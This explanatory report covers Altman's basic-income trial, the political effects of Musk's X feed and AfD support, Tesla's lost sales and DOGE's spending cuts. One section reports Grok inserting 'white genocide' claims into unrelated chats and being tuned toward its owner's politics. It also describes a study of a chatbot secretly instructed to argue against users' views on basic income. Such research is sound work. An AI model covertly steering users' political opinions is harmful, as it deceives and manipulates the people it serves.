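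Altman was more direct in a later interview with the podcaster Theo Von, quoted in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). He said he "used to be really excited" about basic income but now preferred an ownership share in whatever AI creates, because people would feel they were taking part in something that grows more valuable over time. He did not cite the trial there, and the dates make it unlikely that its findings started the change in his view, though they may have reinforced it.

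In 2025 Altman offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI, Semafor reported. He had in mind a mixture of Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, dividends for citizens and taxes on automated labour in a policy paper, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The company called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

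On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman met Sanders that week. In July Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described "very preliminary" talks about OpenAI giving the government 5% of the company, in the hope that other AI labs would give a similar amount.

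The trial gives limited support to this change of direction. Cash did not leave recipients wealthier after three years, so a share they could not sell might do more to build savings, but the researchers did not test one. A cash dividend of the same size would probably affect work much as the monthly payments did. The newer plan also serves Altman's own interests in a way the trial did not. As Axios pointed out, a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models.

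### What the trial achieved

In 2016 Altman said he wanted to learn how a basic income would work, and the trial served that goal well. It took eight years to produce its first major results and ran for three years instead of the planned five, but he got unusually precise answers to several of his questions. Those answers disappointed many of the people who had been hoping for them. Two of the six researchers on the main papers worked at OpenResearch, so the team was not fully independent of its funder. The other four held university posts, and the advance registration and use of employers' records left little room to make basic income look better than the evidence supported.

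Altman tested his idea on a small scale first, which the Gates Foundation had not done with its teacher programme. If basic income had been a mistake, his trial would have affected only 1,000 people, and they were glad of the money. He paid for the work, hired people who knew how to do it and waited for the results. This did not require skill at building technology companies, though having built them made the money easier to find. Corinth and Mayhew count at least 122 cash pilots run by American cities and charities between 2017 and 2025, so somebody would have studied the subject without him, but probably not with payments this large for this long.

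The effect on policy has been small. The clearest legal change came before the payments started, when members of the research team and the Illinois charity worked with state officials to pass a law that let participants keep their food, child care and medical benefits. The findings have since been part of the policy debate but have not resolved it. Pathways to Work, a US government collection of evidence on employment programmes, lists the study, and Mureithi (2026) was still discussing it in November 2026 in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for a basic income network. The United States has no national basic income, and no major law for or against one can be traced to the results.

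## Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter and its effect on political opinion

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. When he bought it, hundreds of millions of people already used the platform, and many of them argued about politics there.

A randomised trial that summer found that X's automatic selection of posts made some users' opinions more conservative, though it did not change which party they supported. Nobody has shown that Musk intended this, and Twitter's software already gave right-wing politicians extra reach before he bought the company. In Germany he openly backed a far-right party, with no clear effect on its vote. His politics probably did more to change opinions of Musk himself, at considerable cost to his car company, Tesla.

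### What Musk promised and what he changed

In April 2022 Musk told Twitter's chairman that he had invested in the company because of "its potential to be the platform for free speech around the globe" (Carpenter, 2022, *Elon Musk's anti-censorship crusade won't solve Twitter's problems*). In October he told advertisers that he wanted a "common digital town square" where people with very different beliefs could debate in a healthy way, and warned that social media might otherwise split into far-left and far-right echo chambers. He also admitted that he might well fail (DW, 2022, *Elon Musk wants Twitter to 'help humanity'*).

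Musk laid off much of the staff, relaxed the rules on what people could post and restored many accounts that the previous managers had banned, including Donald Trump's. He described his policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", meaning that an offensive post could stay up but fewer people would see it. Twitter had used the blue tick to confirm the identity of public figures and news organisations, but Musk made it available to anyone who paid a monthly fee.

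Users of X can choose between two feeds. The *algorithmic feed* ("For you") contains posts that the platform selects and orders for each user, many of them from accounts the user doesn't follow. The *chronological feed* ("Following") shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, before Musk bought the company, but as owner he could decide how it ranked posts.

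Musk's own account gained a great deal from Twitter's algorithmic ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 376 Americans in February 2023, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's posts appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's algorithmic feeds. For the next most visible account, the US president's, the figures were 74 and 68. News organisations such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost much of their audience in the algorithmic feed. That month, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had made engineers boost his posts after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own.

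Accounts that Musk replied to or reposted also reached about four more people per 1,000 in the algorithmic feed than similar accounts he ignored. He had interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts in the sample and 4% of the left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts also posted more material that stirred up conflict, which the algorithm tended to favour. Once Efstratiou and colleagues allowed for these differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, although left-leaning accounts still lost visibility.

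Musk's replies may not have caused the gains, because he may have replied to accounts whose posts were already spreading fast. The finding also doesn't rule out that he favoured the right, because his attention was part of what changed when he bought the company, and removing it from the comparison removes part of his influence.

### The feed experiment of 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether seeing more conservative posts changed people's minds. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. Each participant took part for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because any user could choose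 either feed.

Before the trial, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, moving about half of the chronological users to the algorithmic feed and about half of the algorithmic users to the chronological feed. The table shows how each group that switched differed from similar users who kept their old feed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

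| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
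| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. Chance could easily account for every figure in the last column.

Because a survey with many questions will usually produce a few striking results by chance, the study combined all its questions about policy and current events into one score. Switching the algorithm on moved that score 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take a user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about four times in 1,000.

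The algorithm did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side (the combined estimate was −0.004 standard deviations). The shifts in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

If the algorithm makes people more conservative, they might shift back when they stop using it. The trial should have been able to detect an opposite shift of the same size, because about three times as many people switched the algorithm off as switched it on.

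To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds because the sample contained about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The types of account shown changed more than the political balance. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

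People who switched the algorithm on then began following some of the accounts it showed them, particularly conservative activists. By the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had not switched it on. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had followed. Most longstanding users of the algorithm had probably already followed such accounts, so switching it off could not undo its influence.

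This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they accept that unmeasured differences could explain part of the asymmetry.

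The trial also helps interpret a well-known experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their opinions did not detectably change. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. It could not measure how the algorithm had affected people when they first joined, so it is weaker evidence than many people assumed that feed algorithms have little political effect.

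Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 trial. In a 2020 trial, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect was too small to meet the study's own threshold.

### How much of the effect was due to Musk

The X trial compared two feeds under the same owner. To measure the effect of Musk's ownership, we would also need to know how the algorithmic feed affected opinions under the previous managers, but nobody ran the same trial in 2021. If one had produced the same shift of 0.12 standard deviations, his ownership would have added nothing to the feed's effect.

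Twitter's own researchers measured which politicians the algorithm favoured in 2020. When the company introduced the algorithm, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared how many people in each group saw posts by legislators in seven countries. Amplification of 0% means equal reach in both groups, and 100% means the algorithm doubled a party's reach. In Canada the figure was 43% for the governing Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right had a clear advantage over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, including the United States.

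So Musk did not create the rightward tilt. Later audits found it again, though they used different methods and cannot show whether it grew:

- *The 2022 midterms.* *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers the weeks just before Musk's main changes. The algorithm affected the partisan balance of what people saw, but much less than their own choice of accounts did.
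- *The 2024 presidential election.* Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, set up 120 test accounts, including 30 that followed nobody. Among the 20 accounts that X showed those 30 most often, right-leaning ones received 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9%.
- *Personalisation.* *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed gave left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than the chronological feed, and gave right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content.

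The tilt also doesn't show what Musk wanted. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist interviewed for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the algorithm promotes whatever holds people's attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, which supports his argument. The trial took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, so it cannot show how X affected its users during that campaign or since.

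Musk said he wanted Twitter to be a town square where people with opposing views would meet. In February 2023, the algorithmic feed mixed left-leaning and right-leaning users' sources more than the chronological feed did. But by the autumn of 2024, test accounts that followed a few partisan politicians and news outlets mostly received recommendations from their own side. The 2023 trial found no change in hostility between the parties, so there is little sign that debate became healthier.

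### Musk's support for the AfD in Germany

On 20 December 2024 Musk wrote on X that "only the AfD can save Germany". The AfD (Alternative for Germany) is a far-right party that opposes immigration, and Germany was due to vote on 23 February 2025. Musk later interviewed its leader, Alice Weidel, on X and spoke by video at one of its rallies. His intention to help the party was explicit, whereas any political intention behind the 2023 feed has to be inferred.

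Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, created two test accounts in January 2025 that followed 64 leading politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. The researchers saved the top of each account's feeds every half hour for four weeks. AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of all politicians' posts but made up about 37.9% of politicians' appearances in the algorithmic feed. Politicians from the governing Social Democrats (SPD) wrote 12.5% of the posts but made up 1% of the appearances. Musk's account appeared more often than any other.

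AfD posts drew more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and X's algorithm promotes popular posts. Musk helped make the AfD's posts popular. Responses to Weidel's posts jumped after his endorsement, and responses to the AfD's posts in January were about double those of a month or two earlier. Prama and colleagues found that the AfD still appeared slightly more often than its popularity would predict. But their model explained only about 7% of the variation in which posts appeared, so the finding is weak evidence that X favoured the party directly.

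X gave its users a very distorted picture of public opinion. The same study found more than fifty polls that users had run on X since early November. X polls allow only four answers, so the last column below shows each party's share of the votes cast for these four parties.

| Party | Average in X polls | Share of votes for these four parties |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 44% | 27% |
| Greens | 38% | 15% |
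| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 12% | 37% |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 6% | 21% |

The AfD won 20.8% of the vote, double its share in 2021 and its best national result. Most of that rise came before Musk got involved. Conventional polls already had the party between 17% and 20% in mid-December, and the last ones before the vote put it at 20% or 21%.

Musk could therefore have added two or three points to the AfD's support at most, and probably less. Hours after he endorsed the party, a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people. In January a rejected asylum seeker killed two people with a knife in Aschaffenburg. Both attacks moved the campaign towards immigration, the AfD's main issue. No German experiment compared voters who saw Musk's posts with similar voters who didn't.

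The result of the BSW, a left-wing populist party, gives more reason to doubt that reach on X turned into votes. The party wrote only 1.4% of politicians' posts but had 10.6% of the appearances, a proportionally larger advantage than the AfD's. But its support fell over the winter, and it finished with 4.98% of the vote, just short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament.

The AfD also did well on platforms that Musk doesn't own. Researchers at the University of Potsdam ran test accounts on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X during the last month of the campaign. Across the four platforms, posts with the hashtag #afd reached young users' feeds faster than those of any other party, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Demokratie im Feed* (2025). But Huszár and colleagues had found that in 2020 Twitter generally amplified the AfD less than it did moderate German parties. The AfD's skill at social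 media, X's algorithm, or both could explain the change over the next four years.

### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

Opinions of Musk himself changed far more than anything in the feed experiment. The share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, and the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%, according to NBC polls cited in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025). This was bad for Tesla because Democrats bought most of its cars. The paper estimates that without Musk's political activities, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did.

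The researchers used each county's monthly registrations of electric and hybrid cars and its share of Democratic voters. Tesla's sales had already been growing faster in Democratic counties before Musk bought Twitter, so a plain difference-in-differences comparison would not work. The researchers found two ways around this problem.

One method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. Until October 2022, monthly Tesla sales per 10,000 registered vehicles grew by 0.147 more each month in a wholly Democratic county than in a wholly Republican one. Afterwards they fell by 0.048 a month by the same measure. The difference is 0.195, so the number of lost sales in any month is

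0.195 × months since October 2022 × Democratic share × vehicles in the county ÷ 10,000.

A county with a million vehicles and a 60% Democratic vote would have lost about 280 Tesla sales in October 2024 alone. Nationwide, this method gives a total of 1.02 million lost sales. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars grew by almost the same amount, which suggests that Democrats bought those instead of Teslas.

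The other method subtracts the sales of those other cars from Tesla's sales in each county. Before October 2022, this gap moved similarly in Democratic and Republican counties, particularly in the final year, so a later divergence is better evidence of a reaction to Musk. A buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes the gap by two cars, one lost by Tesla and one gained by the rival, so the researchers halve the result to get 1.26 million lost Tesla sales.

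Car industry analysts also blame Tesla's ageing models and stronger competition, and Gillingham and colleagues accept that both could have hurt sales. These problems would distort the estimate only if they affected Democratic and Republican counties differently. They may have done so, because rivals launched many new electric models after 2022, and those may have appealed most to people in Democratic areas, where electric cars were already popular. In that case, both methods would overstate Musk's effect by including sales that Tesla lost to better cars.

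The estimate is also large enough to warrant caution. It implies that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold about a million cars a year in the United States, roughly the full stated capacity of its American factories, which also supply other countries. In California, buyers registered about 100,000 zero-emission cars in the first three months of 2025. The straight-line method implies that they would otherwise have registered 139,700 more, which would have more than doubled sales.

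The direction of the effect is much easier to believe. In a March 2025 poll, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one. Among Republican voters, 3% said he attracted them to the brand and 7% said he put them off. Musk was free to risk his own money on politics, but Tesla's other shareholders also lost money.

### Grok and the limits of covert persuasion

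Musk also controls Grok, a chatbot built by his company xAI and available on X. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and reversed it.

Other changes to Grok's answers were deliberate. In July 2025 Grok's answer to a user listed misinformation among the greatest threats to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his own concerns. The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions and found that the changes made by that July had moved its answers to the right on more than half.

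These episodes show that an owner can change a chatbot's politics within a day, but not whether its users' politics change as a result. Chatbots can persuade people who agree to a political conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, although Grok was the least persuasive.

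An owner who wanted to influence voters secretly would have to do it while they were asking about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then assigned people by chance to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

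- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

At the end, participants said whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero.

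The lasting difference is probably smaller than the gap between 1 and 21 points, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In an earlier test with the same participants, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it rarely happened. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it. But even the views of people who received the hidden arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the arguments received them more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. One possible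 reason is that the chatbot typically spent only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some users also noticed the persuasion, and the group rated its chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and was less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, so they expect covert persuasion to work even less well on more divisive subjects. But they deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not test what a company could achieve by training a model to favour one side.

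For now, a feed gives its owner many more chances to influence people than a chatbot does. About half of the posts in the 2023 X trial were political, whether or not the user had asked for them. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, about 6% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude touched on politics or social issues, and about 0.5% were about elections or voting.

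## Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk could already influence what people read as the owner of X, and he gained power over the government in January 2025, when President Trump put him in charge of a cost-cutting drive called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk had talked of cutting federal spending by $2 trillion. By November 2025 the government had about 271,000 fewer workers, but it was spending more than before. DOGE also helped close the main American foreign aid agency, and researchers estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have died as a result.

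### What DOGE was in law

Trump set up DOGE on his first day back in office with an executive order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House office that improved government software, as the US DOGE Service, and created a temporary organisation within it that would end on 4 July 2026. DOGE was not a department despite its name, because only Congress can create one. The order gave DOGE's purpose as modernising federal technology and did not mention cutting spending.

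Each agency had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems. But the teams' formal job was to advise. Agency heads kept the power to dismiss staff and cancel contracts, and Congress kept control of the budget.

Musk's position was unclear. Trump named him joint leader with Vivek Ramaswamy, who left almost immediately. In February 2025 the White House told a court that Musk was only an adviser to the president and had no authority to make decisions himself.

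Musk's target for spending cuts fell from $2 trillion to $1 trillion and then to $150 billion, according to the libertarian Cato Institute, which supported DOGE's aims. In a clip replayed in WBUR's *DOGE didn't save taxpayers $1 trillion, after all* (2026), he described the $1 trillion goal as bringing federal spending down from $7 trillion to $6 trillion. That goal is the fairest standard to hold him to, because he was still repeating it two months after DOGE started work and adopted the $150 billion figure only when the larger cuts had failed to appear.

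### Cutting by keyword

DOGE's staff were mostly young people from Musk's companies and other software firms, and few had worked in government. David Fahrenthold, a New York Times reporter who investigated DOGE, told WBUR that the staff searched lists of contracts for words such as "gender" and "consulting" and proposed cancelling what came up, rather than study the many existing reports on government waste.

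At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, an entrepreneur drew up a list of hundreds of contracts to cancel, and the department's leaders accepted it. About four hours later, officials were sending messages in capital letters telling staff to stop. The list included contracts for cancer research and for washing hospital linen. Years earlier, officials had filed some cleaning and radiology services under "consulting", and the entrepreneur had apparently not read every contract.

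To cut staff, DOGE reused an idea from Twitter. In late January 2025, more than 2 million federal workers received an e-mail headed "Fork in the Road", which offered to keep paying them until the end of September if they agreed to resign. About 75,000 accepted at first, according to Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025). Agencies repeated the offer in April, when more people feared dismissal. Close to 140,000 eventually took it, as Bogardus and Waldman (2026) reported in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*.

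In February the government's personnel office also told agencies to dismiss their about 200,000 recently hired staff, who had fewer legal protections.

### Why the method had worked at Twitter

Twitter had about 7,500 employees when Musk bought it in October 2022. In November he dismissed roughly half of them, then sent the rest an e-mail, also headed "A Fork in the Road", telling them to commit to long, intense hours or leave with three months' pay. In April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 people remained. Many engineers had doubted that the site could keep running, but it did, with some failures.

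Musk expected some of his cuts to be mistakes. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography describes a rule he used in his factories, which was to remove so many parts and steps that at least a tenth of them had to be put back. Twitter soon asked some of the people it had dismissed to return.

This approach suited a company that Musk owned, because he could drop any service he considered unnecessary and keep the money. But a federal agency has to carry out the tasks Congress gives it and spend the money Congress provides. If it cancels a contract, the money normally goes back to the agency to spend on something else.

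Pay was also a much larger share of Twitter's costs than of the federal government's. Moynihan points out that federal salaries make up only 5% to 6% of government spending, so even a drastic cut in staff hardly changes the total.

Mistakes at Twitter were also quick to find and easy to correct, because users complain within minutes when a website stops working, and engineers can restore what they removed. But if a hospital loses its radiologists, a patient's cancer may go unnoticed for months. Vittoria Elliott of Wired told WBUR that a data error at a technology company annoys a customer, but a similar error in government can cause someone to lose their Social Security benefits.

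Musk's cuts at Twitter saved money, but he said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The lay-offs showed that a website could run with far fewer people, but they are weaker evidence that rapid cuts make an organisation better at its job.

### Fewer workers, higher spending

Federal employment fell by 271,000, or 9%, between January and November 2025. The Cato Institute calls this the largest peacetime reduction on record. Almost 60% of it came in October, after the people who had accepted the resignation offer left the payroll.

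Some of these departures would have happened without DOGE. In a normal year 6% to 8% of federal workers leave, according to *Federal agencies are rehiring workers and spending more after DOGE's push* (Fowler, Bond and McLaughlin, 2025). In a workforce of 2.4 million, that is 144,000 to 192,000 people. Personnel records cited by Moynihan show 322,049 departures between Trump's inauguration and the end of 2025, roughly 130,000 to 180,000 more than normal. The government hired about 100,000 people over the same period, so the net loss was about 220,000. This count covers fewer kinds of worker than Cato's.

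Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, also wanted a smaller workforce, and a hiring freeze alone would have produced part of the reduction. But Moynihan, a severe critic of DOGE, accepts that Musk made the cuts faster and deeper.

Spending fell over some short periods, such as September 2025, but rose over each of these longer ones:

| Period | Spending | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
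| October 2024 to August 2025 | $6.66 trillion | $376 billion |
| October 2024 to September 2025 (fiscal 2025) | $7.01 trillion | $275 billion |
| January to 19 December 2025 | $7.56 trillion | $423 billion |
| October 2025 to September 2026 (fiscal 2026) | $7.40 trillion | $386 billion |

The increase in federal spending for fiscal 2025 shrank by $101 billion in September, the last month of the fiscal year, because of an accounting entry. The administration recorded a one-off reduction of $131 billion for student loans, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress. The reduction came from a law Congress had passed in July, and most of the money will arrive over many years through larger payments from borrowers. But $72 billion of payments had been moved out of fiscal 2024 because they fell due on weekends, which made the increase look bigger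 than it was. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) implies an increase of about $334 billion, or 5%, after adjusting for both.

The $7.56 trillion figure comes from a Brookings Institution tracker quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *'No, we didn't'*. It is well above the $7.04 trillion for all of 2025 calculated from CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) and earlier issues. The tracker measures cash leaving the Treasury, so it omits the student-loan entry. It probably counts some payments in full when the official accounts first subtract fees and premiums. Cato's figure of $7.6 trillion for only the first 11 months of the year is harder to explain, because CBO's monthly totals for those months add up to about $6.4 trillion.

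Fiscal 2025 includes almost four months before DOGE existed, so fiscal 2026 is a better test. Spending rose to a record that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). About a third of the increase was a rebound from the student-loan entry, and another $144 billion came from the higher cost of servicing the national debt.

DOGE may have kept spending from rising even more, but any savings were too small to stand out against the forecast. In January 2025, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) forecast spending of $7.0 trillion for the fiscal year. Actual spending was $7.01 trillion, even though the student-loan entry lowered the total.

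### Why the cuts could not reach $1 trillion

The Cato Institute had estimated that cutting the federal workforce by 10% would save about $40 billion a year. As a share of spending in fiscal 2025, that is

40 ÷ 7,010 ≈ 0.6%.

It is also only 4% of $1 trillion. At the same rate, dismissing every federal employee would save about $400 billion, less than half of what Musk needed.

Musk could not cut most of the rest of the budget, because Trump had promised to protect defence and the largest benefits, and the government has to pay interest on its debt. According to Fowler and colleagues, about 64% of the budget goes on Social Security, health programmes, veterans and other benefits, 14% on interest and 13% on defence. The remaining 9%, about $630 billion, pays for everything else, from prisons to national parks. If Musk had abolished all of it, he would still have been $370 billion short of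 his target. These proportions were public knowledge before he set the target.

Some of the cuts may increase the deficit. In March 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University estimated that losing 22,000 tax officials would cost the government $8.5 billion in revenue in 2026 and nearly $198 billion over ten years, because fewer people would audit tax returns. Rogelberg reported that more than 17,000 left in 2025.

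### The "wall of receipts"

DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion. It published a list of cancelled contracts, grants and leases, which it called the "wall of receipts". In July 2026 the savings on the list came to $110 billion, about half of the total DOGE claimed. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of the estimates were wrong or had no supporting evidence.

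Many of the errors came from confusing a contract's ceiling with its cost. The ceiling is the most an agency may spend under the contract, like the limit on a credit card. Suppose an agency can order up to $100 million of computer services over ten years, has spent $10 million, and expects to spend another $15 million. Canceling the contract would save about $15 million, even though $90 million remains under the ceiling.

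- If the agency cancels the contract, it saves at most $15 million. DOGE would subtract the $10 million from the ceiling and claim $90 million.
- If the agency lowers the ceiling to $80 million, it saves nothing, because it never expected to spend that much. DOGE would claim $20 million.

In *How Did DOGE Disrupt So Much While Saving So Little?* (New York Times, December 2025), Fahrenthold and three colleagues checked DOGE's largest savings claims. The 13 largest were all wrong, many by hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Some counted the same contract twice, and others treated a lower limit on a contract's spending as money saved. DOGE claimed $312 million in savings for ending a foreign aid agency's computer contract with the consulting firm Accenture. The agency had cancelled the contract, but Fahrenthold told WBUR that about 90% of the claimed saving was bogus.

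Other checks gave similar results. Fowler and colleagues found that the largest claim on the list in October 2025 was $4 billion in savings from an Air Force contract that had so far paid companies about $12,000. Politico was able to check $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings and found that only about $1.4 billion was real, according to Mediaite's *DOGE Saved $1.4 Billion*. The White House insisted that officials had "rigorously scrubbed" the figures, according to Firstpost's *Faulty math and accounting tricks*.

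Agencies also learned to offer DOGE cuts that did not affect their work. One agency reported cancelling a contract with a chaplain in Denver who had died four months earlier.

Some savings were more plausible. According to The Daily Signal, the Energy Department cancelled a $259 million contract for work on appliance standards after paying part of it, and put the saving at $165 million. But only Congress could stop agencies from spending such money on something else. In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $9 billion of spending, mostly foreign aid, which was less than 1% of Musk's $1 trillion goal.

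### Court rulings, rehiring and public services

Judges soon ruled against the mass dismissals. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that the personnel office had no power to dismiss other agencies' staff, and a judge in Maryland ordered the reinstatement of 24,000 people, according to Brookings. Another California judge blocked wider lay-offs in May 2025. The Supreme Court suspended Alsup's reinstatement order in April and the block on wider lay-offs in July, without deciding whether particular dismissals were legal. By then many of the people affected had found other work or accepted the resignation offer.

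DOGE also tried to take over the US Institute of Peace, an independent non-profit that Congress had created. In March 2025, DOGE staff entered the institute's building with police help. A judge ruled the takeover illegal and returned the building to the institute, but a higher court suspended that ruling too.

Agencies had to bring back some of the people they had lost. The Department of Agriculture rehired staff who worked on bird flu, and the government fired and then rehired nuclear weapons staff. The agency that manages federal property offered jobs back to about 285 of the 600 to 700 people it had cut from one division. In March 2026 Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office, said the government probably needed to "hire back" some skills. Musk had expected to restore some of what he cut at Twitter too, but experienced government workers had often retired or moved away.

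The effect on public services is harder to measure. Elizabeth Linos, a professor of public management at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman that waiting times were rising, and a tax official told Fortune that callers waited longer. Nobody has compared the agencies that lost the most staff with similar agencies that lost fewer, so it is unclear how much of any decline DOGE caused.

DOGE's work on data may last longer than its cuts. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from using personal information for a new purpose without telling the public. Officials have combined an immigration database with Social Security and tax records, and Elliott reported that they appear to be using the combined data for immigration enforcement and to check who is registered to vote. Fahrenthold, who had found many errors in DOGE's list of contracts, worried that the same people would make mistakes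 when matching the records of people who share a common name, such as John Smith.

### Deaths from the USAID cuts

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for food, vaccines and medical treatment in poor countries. In its first weeks, DOGE sent USAID staff home and locked them out of their computers. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the rest. Brookings describes USAID as the one agency where firings were not followed by rehiring, because the people harmed were poor and far from American voters.

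Closing USAID saved very little compared with Musk's goal of $1 trillion. The agency cost each American about 17 cents a day, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE Was a Flop* (Ravitch, 2026). For a population of 340 million, that is about $21 billion a year, or 2% of the goal.

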